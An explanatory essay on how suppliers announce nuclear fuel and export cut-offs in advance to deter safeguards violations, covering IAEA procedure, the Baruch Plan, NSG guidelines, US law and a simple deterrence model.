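# Announcing Supply Cut-Offs in Advance to Deter Treaty and Safeguards Violations

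## What does it mean to announce a supply cut-off before anyone has broken the rules?

A country runs its nuclear power stations on imported fuel. While nobody suspects it of anything, its supplier says publicly that deliveries will stop if the country breaks its promise to keep nuclear material out of weapons. If the country's leaders ever consider a secret weapons programme, they will have to weigh the possible loss of that fuel.

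The supplier in this example has made a standing commitment, meaning that it has publicly promised, before any breach, to impose a stated penalty if one occurs. The penalty is a supply cut-off, in which the supplier stops delivering an input because the recipient broke a commitment. Governments have attached such threats to nuclear trade since the early decades of atomic energy, and some recent proposals for limiting the use of AI computing power would attach them to chips. Whether the threats deter anyone depends a good deal on who decides that a breach has happened, how long the decision takes and what the buyer can do in the meantime.

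### Safeguards and the non-compliance finding

Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and monitoring that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Most safeguards rest on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT). Every member outside the five recognised nuclear powers gives up nuclear weapons and signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Under this agreement, the state declares all its nuclear material and lets inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. UNIDIR (2020), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, says the IAEA must verify that declarations are both correct and complete, so inspectors must look for hidden material as well as false entries. Where a state has also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, the IAEA can draw what it calls the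 "broader conclusion", that all of the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use.

The governments that negotiated the 1972 model agreement doubted that inspectors would ever catch a state building a bomb. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) shows from the negotiating history that they therefore set a lower threshold for action. The IAEA may act if it cannot verify that no diversion has occurred, and diversion covers any use of nuclear material for a forbidden purpose, including undeclared material. A state can meet this threshold simply by refusing to let inspectors work, even if no one establishes what it has to hide.

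Inspectors who suspect a violation report it to the IAEA's Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board can demand urgent action from the state but must give it every reasonable opportunity to explain itself. If the Board remains unsatisfied, it can make a non-compliance finding, a formal decision that the state has broken its safeguards agreement. The IAEA's Statute then requires the Board to call for an immediate remedy and to report the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

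By 2022 the Board had reported Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Carlson is surprised that the IAEA still has no accepted definition of non-compliance after six cases.

Iran has since gone through the procedure again. In June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find it in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material, MyJoyOnline reported. The Board did not report the finding to the Security Council until September 2026, fifteen months later. Sanctions were still unlikely because Russia and China could veto them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026).

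### Why fuel is a lever

Most power reactors need enriched uranium because natural uranium contains too little of the fissile isotope. Few companies enrich uranium for export, mainly Russia's Rosatom, the British-Dutch-German firm Urenco and France's Orano. Most of the thirty or so countries with nuclear power buy at least part of their fuel from abroad. A reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, but a buyer cannot change supplier quickly, because fuel assemblies must fit the reactor's design and a regulator has to approve any new make.

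A fuel cut-off takes effect slowly, because a reactor keeps running on the fuel already in its core and a cautious buyer stockpiles more. Its effect depends on the substitution time, which is how long the state needs to find another supplier or make the fuel itself. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so a state that builds one to replace its supplier also shortens its route to a weapon. The 2015 agreement with Iran capped enrichment at 3.67 percent, but by June 2025, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the country held about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, not far short of the 90 percent that a weapon needs. A fuel cut-off therefore has the most effect on the states that are furthest from a bomb.

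### What a standing commitment is not

Discussions of sanctions often group together practices that work differently. A threat made during a crisis addresses one named state already under suspicion. In 2002, for example, the Security Council told Iraq that it had a "final opportunity to comply", as NTI's *United Nations Security Council (UNSC)* recounts. Iraq had by then been under sanctions for more than a decade and had long since chosen its course. A standing commitment to cut off supplies to violators addresses governments that have not yet decided whether to break the rules.

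A penalty that governments devise after a breach is different from one they announce in advance. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, and five days later the UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo, a ban on luxury goods, an asset freeze and a travel ban. North Korea's leaders may well have expected some penalty, but no one had told them what it would be, so the measures are poor evidence of how an announced penalty would have worked.

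A supplier may also deny supply when there has been no breach, as when it refuses to sell enrichment equipment to anyone. This can slow a weapons programme, but it gives the refused buyer no reason to comply with the rules, because compliance would not bring the goods. A supplier that threatens a cut-off must therefore also promise to keep delivering for as long as the buyer complies. The Chemical Weapons Convention contains a mixed case. It bars members from selling certain chemicals to non-member states, which penalises those states for not joining rather than for breaking a promise.

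### The choices in designing one

A standing commitment has to specify what triggers it, who decides that the trigger has occurred, what the recipient loses and in what steps, how much discretion remains, and how supply resumes. In *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, Goldschmidt (2018), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, proposes, for example, that the Security Council adopt one general resolution before any particular case arises. If the IAEA's Board then found a state non-compliant, the Council would, at the IAEA's request, automatically adopt a second resolution obliging the state to give inspectors wider access, suspend its fuel-cycle work and accept separate safeguards agreements on each of its nuclear facilities. If the Director General could not report within 60 days that the state was meeting these demands, the Council would meet at once to vote on sanctions. The outcome of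 the vote and the severity of any sanctions would not be fixed in advance. The wider access would end when the IAEA reached its broader conclusion about the state.

The trigger for a cut-off determines which states it affects. In the cases of South Korea (2004) and Egypt (2005 to 2008), both states had failed to declare nuclear material or activities. The IAEA Board considered the breaches very serious but did not find either state in non-compliance, and Carlson points to poor training, weak regulation and misunderstanding in both countries. Both would have lost supply if any failure to declare triggered a cut-off, but not if the trigger were a Board finding of non-compliance. The stricter trigger is quicker to apply and harder to dispute, but it penalises states for confusion as well as for deliberate concealment.

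Tying the cut-off to a Board finding also leaves the decision to governments. According to *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, the IAEA's staff make a technical assessment, and the Board determines whether it amounts to non-compliance. Board members may hesitate longer to make a finding if they know it will automatically cut off a friendly state's fuel. The supplier could decide for itself, which would be faster, but then others would have to trust its evidence. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia, and failed to convince many of its own allies. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, traces a lasting distrust of American evidence to that episode, and adds that some governments find it more convenient to dispute evidence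 than to act on it.

If a recipient breaks the rules, the supplier can stop future deliveries but can take away little else. Many nuclear contracts include a right of return, which lets the supplier demand back material and equipment after a breach, but Goldschmidt thinks it unrealistic to expect a state that has left the NPT and expelled the inspectors to hand anything over. Drafters can also set penalties in steps, known as graduated sanctions. Goldschmidt would distinguish between violators by how they behave after discovery. Libya cooperated, and its case went to the Security Council in 2004 "for information purposes only". He thinks the case of a state that conceals and delays should go there for action.

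Discretion is the hardest question, because a cut-off also hurts the supplier, which loses a customer and perhaps an ally. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, observed that a threat can deter even if carrying it out would injure the one who makes it, provided that the other side believes it; his example is a pedestrian who stops trucks by walking out in front of them. A supplier can try to make its threat believable by giving up some of its freedom to relent. Goldschmidt's plan does this only in part, since it makes the meeting automatic but leaves the outcome open. The 2015 agreement with Iran went further with a snapback, a procedure that restores suspended sanctions unless a new decision stops it, so a veto cannot block them. But even an automatic penalty requires agreement on who may trigger it. When the United States invoked the snapback in August 2020, Britain, France and Germany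 replied that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the agreement in 2018, and the Council's president declined to act.

Restoring supply tends to get less thought than punishing violations. The Security Council resolution on the Iran agreement, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), tied the end of sanctions to reports by the IAEA's Director General, one confirming that Iran had taken specified steps and another that all its nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Without a condition like this for restoring supply, a state that has lost it has no reason to return to compliance.

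### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made the classic argument for planning the consequences of cheating in advance. He set it out in a research memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), and then in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?" (January 1961). The debate then was about a nuclear test ban and focused on how to detect violations. Iklé thought detection was half the problem, because even very good inspection will not deter a government that believes it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted by Roberts).

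The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk supports his argument. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, and this one stood some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) conclude that the likelihood of detection did not stop the Soviet government from building it. Moscow assumed it could bear the American response.

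Iklé saw several reasons why democracies might fail to respond. The injured government may not want to endanger policies that seem more important than a past violation. Its public must find the evidence authoritative and impartial. World attention to a violation fades quickly. Effective countermeasures require what he called a "double sacrifice" (heavier military spending and the risk of a sharper arms race), and some citizens will oppose them for fear of war. The violator can also exploit the weaknesses of international organisations. Iklé expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and doubted that they would hold up without military measures behind them.

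Iklé also distinguished measures that only restore the situation before the agreement from measures that go further. If the worst outcome of cheating is a return to the starting point, the cheat risks little: "heads you lose, tails we're even". Iklé was writing about weapons, but the point also applies to supply. A state that receives fuel for ten years, uses the time to build a secret enrichment plant and then loses its deliveries may be no worse off than if it had never signed. To deter such a state, a cut-off has to come while the state still needs the supplier, or do it more harm than the supply did it good.

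A standing commitment is one answer to Iklé, since it moves the decision to a time when no friendly government is accused of a violation. Koch and colleagues recommend something similar, that the United States work out in advance which violations are likely and how it would respond. They concede that governments may be reluctant to reveal that they are preparing for cheating, but they think that revealing it would itself deter. They also warn against drawing lines that a government is not prepared to defend. Violations can also be hard to foresee. When the United States signed the 1972 treaty, its officials thought an illegal radar was very unlikely because they would almost certainly detect one.

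### Deterring a breach and reversing one

A threat that would keep a government from starting a weapons programme may not make it give one up. Once a government has broken the rules, it has already spent the money and trained the people, and it may no longer need the supplier. To comply, it would also have to dismantle what it has built and back down publicly.

Iran's nuclear programme advanced while the IAEA's Board deliberated. In November 2003, when the IAEA had already documented Iran's undeclared activities, Iran had no operating plant to convert uranium for enrichment and no operating centrifuge plant at Natanz. The IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council in early 2006, and the Council passed its first binding resolution that December. By then, in Goldschmidt's judgment, the situation was practically irreversible. Pressure after a breach can also lead a state to restrict inspectors'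 access. Davenport (2025) reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that a Board resolution of November 2025 prompted Iran to cancel an arrangement for resuming inspections at sites that Israel and the United States had bombed that June, although the bombing had done far more than any resolution to end the inspections in the first place.

The record of efforts to reverse violations is visible and mostly discouraging. Roberts found few cases before 2001 in which compliance was restored without a change of regime. Koch and colleagues studied German rearmament after 1919, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq and North Korea. No threat prevented the breach in any of these four cases, and only the radar dispute ended peacefully. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1989 to dismantle the radar, six years after its discovery.

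We can learn little about deterrence from that last result, because all four cases are violations. Governments that a threat has deterred never come up for punishment, so the cases on record are the ones where it failed, which researchers call a selection effect. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may look skewed, and reply that arms control agreements which nobody ever violated are rare. But an agreement with many members can fail to deter one of them and still deter others. The NPT has about 190 members, and the IAEA had reported six states by 2022. Those figures do not show that the threat of punishment worked either, since most of the rest may never have wanted a bomb. To find out whether it did, one has to look for governments that wanted or at least considered a weapon, but held back because of what they stood to lose.

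## Which treaties and laws have announced supply cut-offs in advance?

Since 1946, diplomats and legislators have written about half a dozen texts that set out what nuclear trade a state could lose by breaking its commitments. Most of them allow suppliers to stop deliveries but do not require it. Only a 1978 US law requires a cut-off, and the president can waive it.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

The United States made the earliest proposal while it was still the only country with a bomb. Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate, presented it to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, manage every plant that could make bomb material in dangerous quantities, and license all other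 atomic work. Countries could still run research reactors and produce some power. The Authority, as a near-monopoly supplier, would lease them "denatured" fuel, which was supposed to be hard to use in weapons.

Baruch said little about withdrawing supply, however, because he had heavier punishments in mind. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible" for five violations:

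- possessing or using an atomic bomb
- possessing or separating material fit for one
- seizing a plant that belonged to the Authority or held its licence
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work
- running dangerous projects without a licence or against its terms

He specified fairly precisely what would trigger penalties but left the negotiators to decide what the penalties would be, suggesting only that individuals might be punished on the principles of the Nuremberg trials.

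Baruch insisted on certainty because he expected very little warning. He estimated that once the Authority had built plants around the world, a country that seized one could make a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He could not count on the Security Council to act in that time because of the veto, so he argued that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements."

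Delegates applauded the speech and then, according to Time's *International*, criticised the veto clause among themselves as "unrealistic". The Commission nevertheless adopted the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never came into force. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, again objected to the loss of the veto and was expected to oppose the plan in the Security Council.

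The veto was probably not the only obstacle. Under Baruch's plan the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working, but Gromyko wanted the weapons banned first, with each state punishing violations under its own law. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. Even without a veto, punishing a great power by force would have meant war.

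### Article XII of the IAEA Statute, 1956

Ten years later governments settled for a much weaker agency, the IAEA. Its founders expected it to broker and store nuclear fuel. Members would make material available to it, other members would submit projects, and the Board of Governors would approve the projects and arrange supplies. The recipient would promise not to use the help for any military purpose. The Statute's penalties follow from this arrangement, since an agency that supplies fuel can also withhold it.

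Two passages of Article XII deal with a breach. Paragraph A.7 lists, among the Agency's "rights and responsibilities", the power to suspend or end assistance and to withdraw materials and equipment supplied for a project. The Agency can use this power when a non-compliant state has not taken the requested corrective steps within a reasonable time. Under paragraph C, if the Board finds non-compliance after an inspectors' report, it "shall" demand a remedy and report the breach. If the state still does not comply, the Board "may" cut or suspend assistance, call for the return of what the state has received, or both.

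The Board must publicise a violation but need not punish it, and later treaties and laws carry the same distinction. The Statute doesn't say how long a "reasonable time" is or how a state gets its assistance back, though a full correction would presumably remove the grounds for withholding it. Suspending a member's rights is harder still, because the Board must recommend it, the General Conference of all members must approve it by two-thirds of those voting, and the member must have "persistently violated" the Statute or an agreement made under it.

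The power also covers less trade than its wording suggests. Although Paragraph C refers to assistance "by the Agency or by a member", Article XII covers only Agency projects and other arrangements in which the parties have asked for safeguards. The model safeguards agreement for NPT members carries over those penalties only "where applicable". Governments and companies sold most reactors and fuel directly to their customers, so the IAEA itself can withdraw mainly technical help, such as training, advice and laboratory equipment. The Euratom Treaty of 1957 and, much later, the Chemical Weapons Convention arranged their penalties in steps instead.

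Even the duty to report has made the Board cautious. *UN Security Council's Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Mutalov, 2025) describes the Board's response after inspectors found gaps in North Korea's declaration of its nuclear material. In February 1993 the Board censured North Korea for failing to cooperate and gave it a last chance to open two more sites. Despite strong evidence, the resolution deliberately avoided the word "non-compliance", which would have obliged the Board to report the case to the Security Council. North Korea announced in March that it was leaving the NPT anyway, and the Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April. The Board had hesitated for five weeks, even though the finding did not automatically cut off supply.

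### The suppliers' guidelines of 1978

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on terms of sale. They became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), and had grown to fifteen by the time they finished. Their text is dated 21 September 1977, but they released it only in early 1978, as *Guidelines for nuclear transfers, the Nuclear Suppliers' Group* (2010) notes.

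Governments adopted the export guidelines without a treaty, each writing separately to the IAEA's Director General to say that it had decided to follow them. The letters, collected in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), include several reservations. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland wrote that they did not yet have the laws to apply the rules on technology in full. Italy wrote that the undertaking could not limit its rights and obligations under other agreements, in particular the NPT's article on peaceful nuclear energy.

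The guidelines cover breaches in a single paragraph. If a supplier believes that a customer has violated the understandings behind a sale, especially by exploding a nuclear device or by ending or violating IAEA safeguards, the suppliers "should consult promptly" to establish what has happened. They should then agree on an appropriate response, which "could include the termination of nuclear transfers to that recipient". The suppliers can judge the facts among themselves without waiting for the IAEA, but the paragraph doesn't require any supplier to stop a shipment and sets no deadline for the consultations.

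The paragraph's only firm commitment is that suppliers, while consulting each other, "will not act in a manner that could prejudice" measures that another supplier may take. A government that suspended deliveries could thus expect its competitors not to take the order, at least for a while. Fear of losing sales was a large part of the problem, and the letters refer openly to removing safeguards "from the field of commercial competition".

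In April 1977, Canada proposed making the guidelines binding, in part by changing "should" to "shall", according to NonPro Archive's *Pages 27-30 from FCO 66912* (2023), which summarises a British government file. The published text kept "should" almost throughout.

### The American law of 1978

Two months after the suppliers sent their letters, the US Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Two of its changes to the Atomic Energy Act, the basic American law on nuclear matters, directly concern supply cut-offs. They are in Section 123, which governs the terms on which the United States agrees to trade, and Section 129, which governs what happens to American exports after a breach.

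Under section 123, the United States must conclude an agreement for cooperation with another country before it can export reactors, reactor fuel or major components there. The 1978 Act lists the terms that the agreement must contain. One of them, the right of return, allows the United States to demand back the material and equipment it has supplied, along with any plutonium or other special nuclear material produced with them, if the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends or repudiates an agreement for IAEA safeguards. Many American agreements of the 1950s and 1960s already let the United States reclaim its exports, but the Act required the clause in all new agreements except those with nuclear-weapon states and certain military ones.

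The extension to plutonium matters because some of the uranium in reactor fuel turns into plutonium inside the reactor. A country that has run an American reactor for twenty years may have little fresh American fuel left to return, but it will have a large stock of spent fuel from which it could extract plutonium for bombs. The right of return gives the United States a legal claim to that stock, but because spent fuel is highly radioactive, it would be even harder than other goods to recover from an unwilling country.

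The statutory minimum also doesn't cover a state that cheats on its safeguards but formally keeps them in force. Such a state has neither exploded a device nor ended an agreement, so the minimum clause gives the United States no right to reclaim anything from it. American negotiators have often filled this gap. The 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates, for example, extends the right to material violations of safeguards and to enrichment or reprocessing on Emirati territory. In all these agreements the United States may choose whether to use the right. The president can leave the clause out if he determines that insisting on it would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or endanger national security, but Congress must then vote to approve the agreement.

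Section 129 is much closer to a standing commitment. It says that no nuclear material, equipment or sensitive nuclear technology "shall be exported" to a non-nuclear-weapon state once the president finds that, at any time since the Act took effect, the state has done one of four things:

- exploded a nuclear device
- ended or repudiated IAEA safeguards
- materially violated a safeguards agreement
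- carried out work with nuclear material that has direct significance for making a bomb, without making sufficient progress towards stopping it

Other triggers apply to any country, including the nuclear powers. They cover material violations of an agreement with the United States, help for another state's bomb-related work, and certain sales of reprocessing technology.

The president decides both when the cut-off begins and whether to waive it. It begins only when he makes a finding, and the law sets no deadline for making one. An IAEA finding of non-compliance may influence him, but it does not trigger the American ban by itself. After making a finding, he can waive the ban on the same grounds that allow him to leave a clause out of an agreement. He must first send Congress his reasons and wait through sixty days of its session, during which Congress can pass a resolution against the waiver.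 Congress would find it hard to stop a waiver this way, because since the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983, such a resolution binds a president only if he signs it or two-thirds of each house override his veto.

Most of the four triggers have no expiry date. A state can escape the last one by stopping its bomb-related work, but after a nuclear explosion or a safeguards violation it would need a waiver or a new law. India, which tested weapons in 1998, got a new law in 2006, when Congress authorised the president to lift the ban for the planned US–India agreement. Under the text, most violators therefore gain nothing by correcting their behaviour.

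Congress paired the threat with a promise of continued supply. The Act makes it American policy to confirm that the United States is a reliable supplier to nations with effective non-proliferation policies. It also instructs the government to negotiate common sanctions with other countries, so that a violator could not switch to another supplier. Congress applied the same technique to foreign aid in the Glenn and Pressler amendments, which also set penalties in advance.

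### The suppliers' revision of 2005

The common sanctions were slow to arrive. The NSG was inactive from 1978 to 1991, according to its history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). After Iraq's secret programme came to light, the members agreed in 1992 to supply reactors, fuel and similar goods only to states with IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities. They next considered how to respond to a breach at their annual meeting in Oslo in 2005.

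The revised text appeared the following year in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (2006). It keeps the 1978 consultation paragraph and adds a sequence of responses concerning goods on the "trigger list", so called because exporting them triggers a requirement for safeguards in the buyer's country.

Under the guidelines, when suppliers begin to consult over a suspected violation, each should now consider suspending deliveries until they agree on a response. If the IAEA reports that a customer has breached its safeguards agreement, suppliers should consider suspending deliveries for as long as the investigation lasts. The guidelines restrict this to serious breaches of proliferation concern, which would spare a state whose officials had only kept poor records.

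The language becomes firmer once the IAEA's Board has acted. Suppliers then "support the suspension" of transfers, in particular if the Board has found the state in non-compliance, required it to take specific steps to return to compliance, or decided that the IAEA can no longer verify that nothing has been diverted. These triggers are broader than the one in the IAEA Statute. The Board's February 1993 resolution on North Korea, which avoided the word "non-compliance" but demanded access to two sites, would probably have met the second. The third matches the lower threshold in the 1972 model safeguards agreement.

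The members also promised to hold an extraordinary meeting within one month of the Board's action to compare national policies and decide on a response. Under the same paragraph, however, the authority to suspend rests with national governments or the Security Council. The paragraph also exempts certain exports needed to operate existing reactors safely in countries without full safeguards. The suppliers had set a deadline for a discussion but left its outcome open, much as Goldschmidt would later propose for the Security Council.

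A separate addition covers goods already delivered. If the IAEA decides that it can no longer apply safeguards in a country, the supplier and the recipient should work out other means of verification. A recipient that rejects them should let the supplier take back the listed items and any derived from them. This version of the right of return takes effect late, because the recipient can first negotiate over substitute inspections. The clause was still in the July 2023 edition of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023).

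In 2026, the NSG described the Oslo procedure as a way to suspend transfers "through national decisions". It added that its guidelines are not legally binding, that members apply them through their own laws, and that the group has no mechanism for limiting supply and takes no collective decisions on export licences. A customer trying to predict the consequences of a breach would therefore have to study each supplier's law.

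### Resolution 1887 and withdrawal from the treaty

These rules left a problem with states that leave the NPT. Any member may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Its comprehensive safeguards agreement normally lapses at the same time, so a state could import reactors as a member in good standing, then withdraw and keep them without inspections. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 but suspended it a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003, it declared the suspension over and its withdrawal immediate. Mutalov notes that most legal experts rejected this way of counting the notice period, but North Korea did not return to the treaty.

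On 24 September 2009, heads of state and government unanimously adopted Security Council Resolution 1887. It encouraged supplier states to export nuclear goods only on condition that they could demand them back, along with any special nuclear material produced with them. Suppliers could use this right if the recipient terminated its safeguards agreement, withdrew from it, or was found by the IAEA's Board to be in non-compliance. The non-compliance condition covers a state that cheats without leaving its agreement, a case that section 123 does not require American agreements to cover.

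Suppliers were not obliged to follow the advice. The effect of a Security Council resolution depends heavily on its verbs. Mutalov explains that "decides" is generally understood to create a legal duty, while "urges", "recommends" and "calls upon" ordinarily do not, and "encourages" is no stronger. The Council did undertake to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay" and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations committed before it left. It specified no penalty for either case, and any binding measure would still need a new resolution.

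Section 123 already made most of this advice unnecessary in the United States. Washington signed a cooperation agreement with Thailand in January 2025, and announced that it had completed negotiations with Saudi Arabia that November and with Armenia in February 2026. The statute requires a right of return in all three agreements unless the president exempts one of them and Congress approves the exemption. But it guarantees only the narrower American triggers, so Washington could reclaim its exports after a mere finding of non-compliance only if the negotiators added that trigger.

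### Which of these are commitments?

The table sets out the terms of each instrument. "Mandatory" refers to what a supplier or institution must do once the trigger has occurred.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who decides | What the recipient loses | Mandatory? | Waiver or end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946, never in force) | Five listed violations | Not settled, but no state could veto | Left to the negotiators | Intended to be | None proposed |
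| IAEA Statute, Article XII (1956) | Non-compliance that the state does not correct in a reasonable time | IAEA Board; General Conference for membership rights | Assistance, supplied items, membership rights | Reporting yes, penalties no | No procedure for restoring assistance |
| NSG guidelines (1978) | Suspected violation, especially a nuclear explosion or a breach of safeguards | Suppliers, after consulting each other | Possibly all nuclear transfers | No | None stated |
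| US Atomic Energy Act, section 123 (as amended 1978) | Nuclear explosion, or ending of IAEA safeguards | US government | Supplied items and the nuclear material made with them | The clause yes, its use no | President may exempt an agreement if Congress approves |
| US Atomic Energy Act, section 129 (1978) | Nuclear explosion, ending or material violation of safeguards, bomb-related work, and others | President | Future US nuclear exports | Yes, after a presidential finding | Presidential waiver, after review by Congress; most triggers never expire |
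| NSG guidelines (2005 revision) | Board finding, Board demand for specific corrective steps, or inability to verify | Each government | Future deliveries of listed items | A meeting within a month (politically), suspension no | Some safety-related exports exempt; no stated end |
| Resolution 1887 (2009) | Ending of safeguards, withdrawal, or non-compliance finding | Each supplier, if its contracts include the right | Supplied items and the nuclear material made with them | No | None stated |

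Only section 129 is a standing commitment to a supply cut-off, and a reluctant president can easily avoid it by never making the finding that triggers it. If he does make the finding, he can waive the cut-off only by explaining himself to Congress and waiting. The Baruch Plan aimed at a stricter commitment than any of the others, but it was never adopted.

The IAEA Statute and the 2005 guidelines contain more limited commitments, to report a violation or hold a meeting. These make it harder for governments to ignore a breach, and the Board's choice of words in 1993 suggests that governments take them seriously. But a would-be violator learns from them only that others will discuss its conduct. Section 123 and Resolution 1887 concern what suppliers write into their contracts, and a supplier with a right of return can always decline to use it. Neither provides a penalty that takes effect by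 default, like the snapback in the 2015 Iran agreement.

Section 129 also binds only the United States. Until the mid-1970s the United States had a near-monopoly on enriched uranium outside the communist world, and an American cut-off would have left most customers without another supplier. By 1978 the Soviet Union was selling enrichment services to Western Europe, and European producers were building their own capacity. Under the texts available that year, a government that committed a violation risked losing its American fuel, while the other suppliers had promised to consult.

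## When should the threat of a cut-off deter?

After 1978, a government considering a secret weapons programme could read in American law that it might lose its reactor fuel. Whether this deterred it would depend on what it hoped to gain, how likely it thought detection and punishment were, and how long it could manage without American fuel. A short formula can combine these factors. Nobody can reliably estimate most of its terms for a real country, but the formula shows which weaknesses in a threat can be fixed by announcing it in advance.

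### The condition

Suppose a government would gain B by breaking its commitment. If inspectors catch it and its supplier carries out the threat, deliveries stop, and the government loses L for each year it lacks the input. The loss begins when stockpiles run out, S years after the cut-off, and ends when the government has found another supplier or can make the input itself, T years after the cut-off (the substitution time). The total loss is L × (T − S), or zero if the stockpile outlasts the substitution time.

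The government may also escape the loss. Inspectors detect the breach with probability p, and the supplier then carries out the penalty with probability q. The threat deters if the average loss is greater than the gain:

p × q × L × (T − S) > B

This simplified model ignores discounting, the tendency to give a loss some years away less weight than a gain today, which would usually make deterrence harder. It also assumes that a government keeps everything it gained even after inspectors catch it, and cares only about average outcomes. The probabilities are the government's own estimates, so a supplier that is certain to act will not deter customers who expect it to relent.

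Suppose a breach is worth 10 units to a government, which would lose 6 units for each year without supply. The substitution time is four years and the stockpile covers one of them, so a cut-off would mean a loss of 18, nearly twice what the breach is worth. But if the chance of detection is 0.5 and the chance of punishment after detection is 0.8, the average loss is only 7.2, and the threat does not deter. An advance commitment that makes punishment certain after detection raises the average loss to 9, which is still too little. If inspectors also raise the chance of detection to 0.6, the average loss reaches 10.8 and the threat deters.

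| Chance of detection (p) | Chance of punishment (q) | Average loss | Deters a breach worth 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 7.2 | No |
| 0.5 | 1 | 9 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 8.6 | No |
| 0.6 | 1 | 10.8 | Yes |

A commitment to punish adds most to deterrence where detection is already good, because the chances of detection and punishment multiply. Making punishment certain adds 1.8 to the average loss when inspectors catch half of all breaches, but less than 0.4 when they catch one in ten. Iklé was right that detection is only half the problem, but an announced penalty can't make up for poor inspection.

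No commitment, however firm, could deter this government from a breach worth more than 18. Something like this may have happened before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In December 2021 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, warned Russia of "high-impact economic measures that we have refrained from pursuing in the past", according to the London Defence Conference's *Do sanctions deter* (2024). The Biden administration threatened to disconnect Russia's largest financial institutions, restrict exports of American-designed technology and halt the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline. An invasion is impossible to hide, and Western governments did follow through. Hybrid CoE (2024), a European centre that studies hybrid threats, argues that these governments had underestimated how much Ukraine mattered to the Kremlin. The threat was made to one state in a crisis, but a standing commitment would have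 faced the same difficulty.

The yearly loss is also easy to misjudge, because it depends on what the buyer would have gained from the missing deliveries, not on their price. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a powerful country that sells an input and threatens to withhold it from firms that refuse its demands. In the model, a firm will give up at most the profit it earns with the input. This is in effect the condition above when detection and punishment are both certain. For a nuclear power station, the relevant loss would be the value of the electricity, which is far greater than the cost of the fuel.

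The same model suggests a reason to threaten governments as well as companies. A supplier that targets firms one by one may have strong leverage over some but little over those whose behaviour it wants to change. A government has to consider the losses of all its industries together, so the supplier can use one industry's dependence to influence an unrelated activity. A fuel cut-off relies on this because the electricity company that would lose the fuel is not usually the organisation building the bomb.

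### What an announcement adds

A supplier has good reason to threaten a cut-off before a breach but much less reason to carry it out afterwards. The cut-off cannot undo the breach, and *International Economic Sanctions* lists its drawbacks as lost trade, the expense of enforcement and possible retaliation. A government that foresees the supplier's reluctance will consider punishment far from certain.

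In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguishes two ways leaders can make a threat believable. They can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever the other side does. Or they can tie their hands, by taking a step that harms them only if someone challenges them and they fail to respond. Fearon was thinking mainly of the political damage leaders suffer at home when they abandon a public threat.

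A standing commitment ties the supplier's hands. Suppose the supplier would lose 3 in trade by carrying out a cut-off. If it can quietly drop the matter without penalty, it probably will. But if it has publicly promised to act, or a law requires it to, and it would lose 4 by backing down, it loses less by carrying out the cut-off. The supplier loses nothing from the promise while every customer complies.

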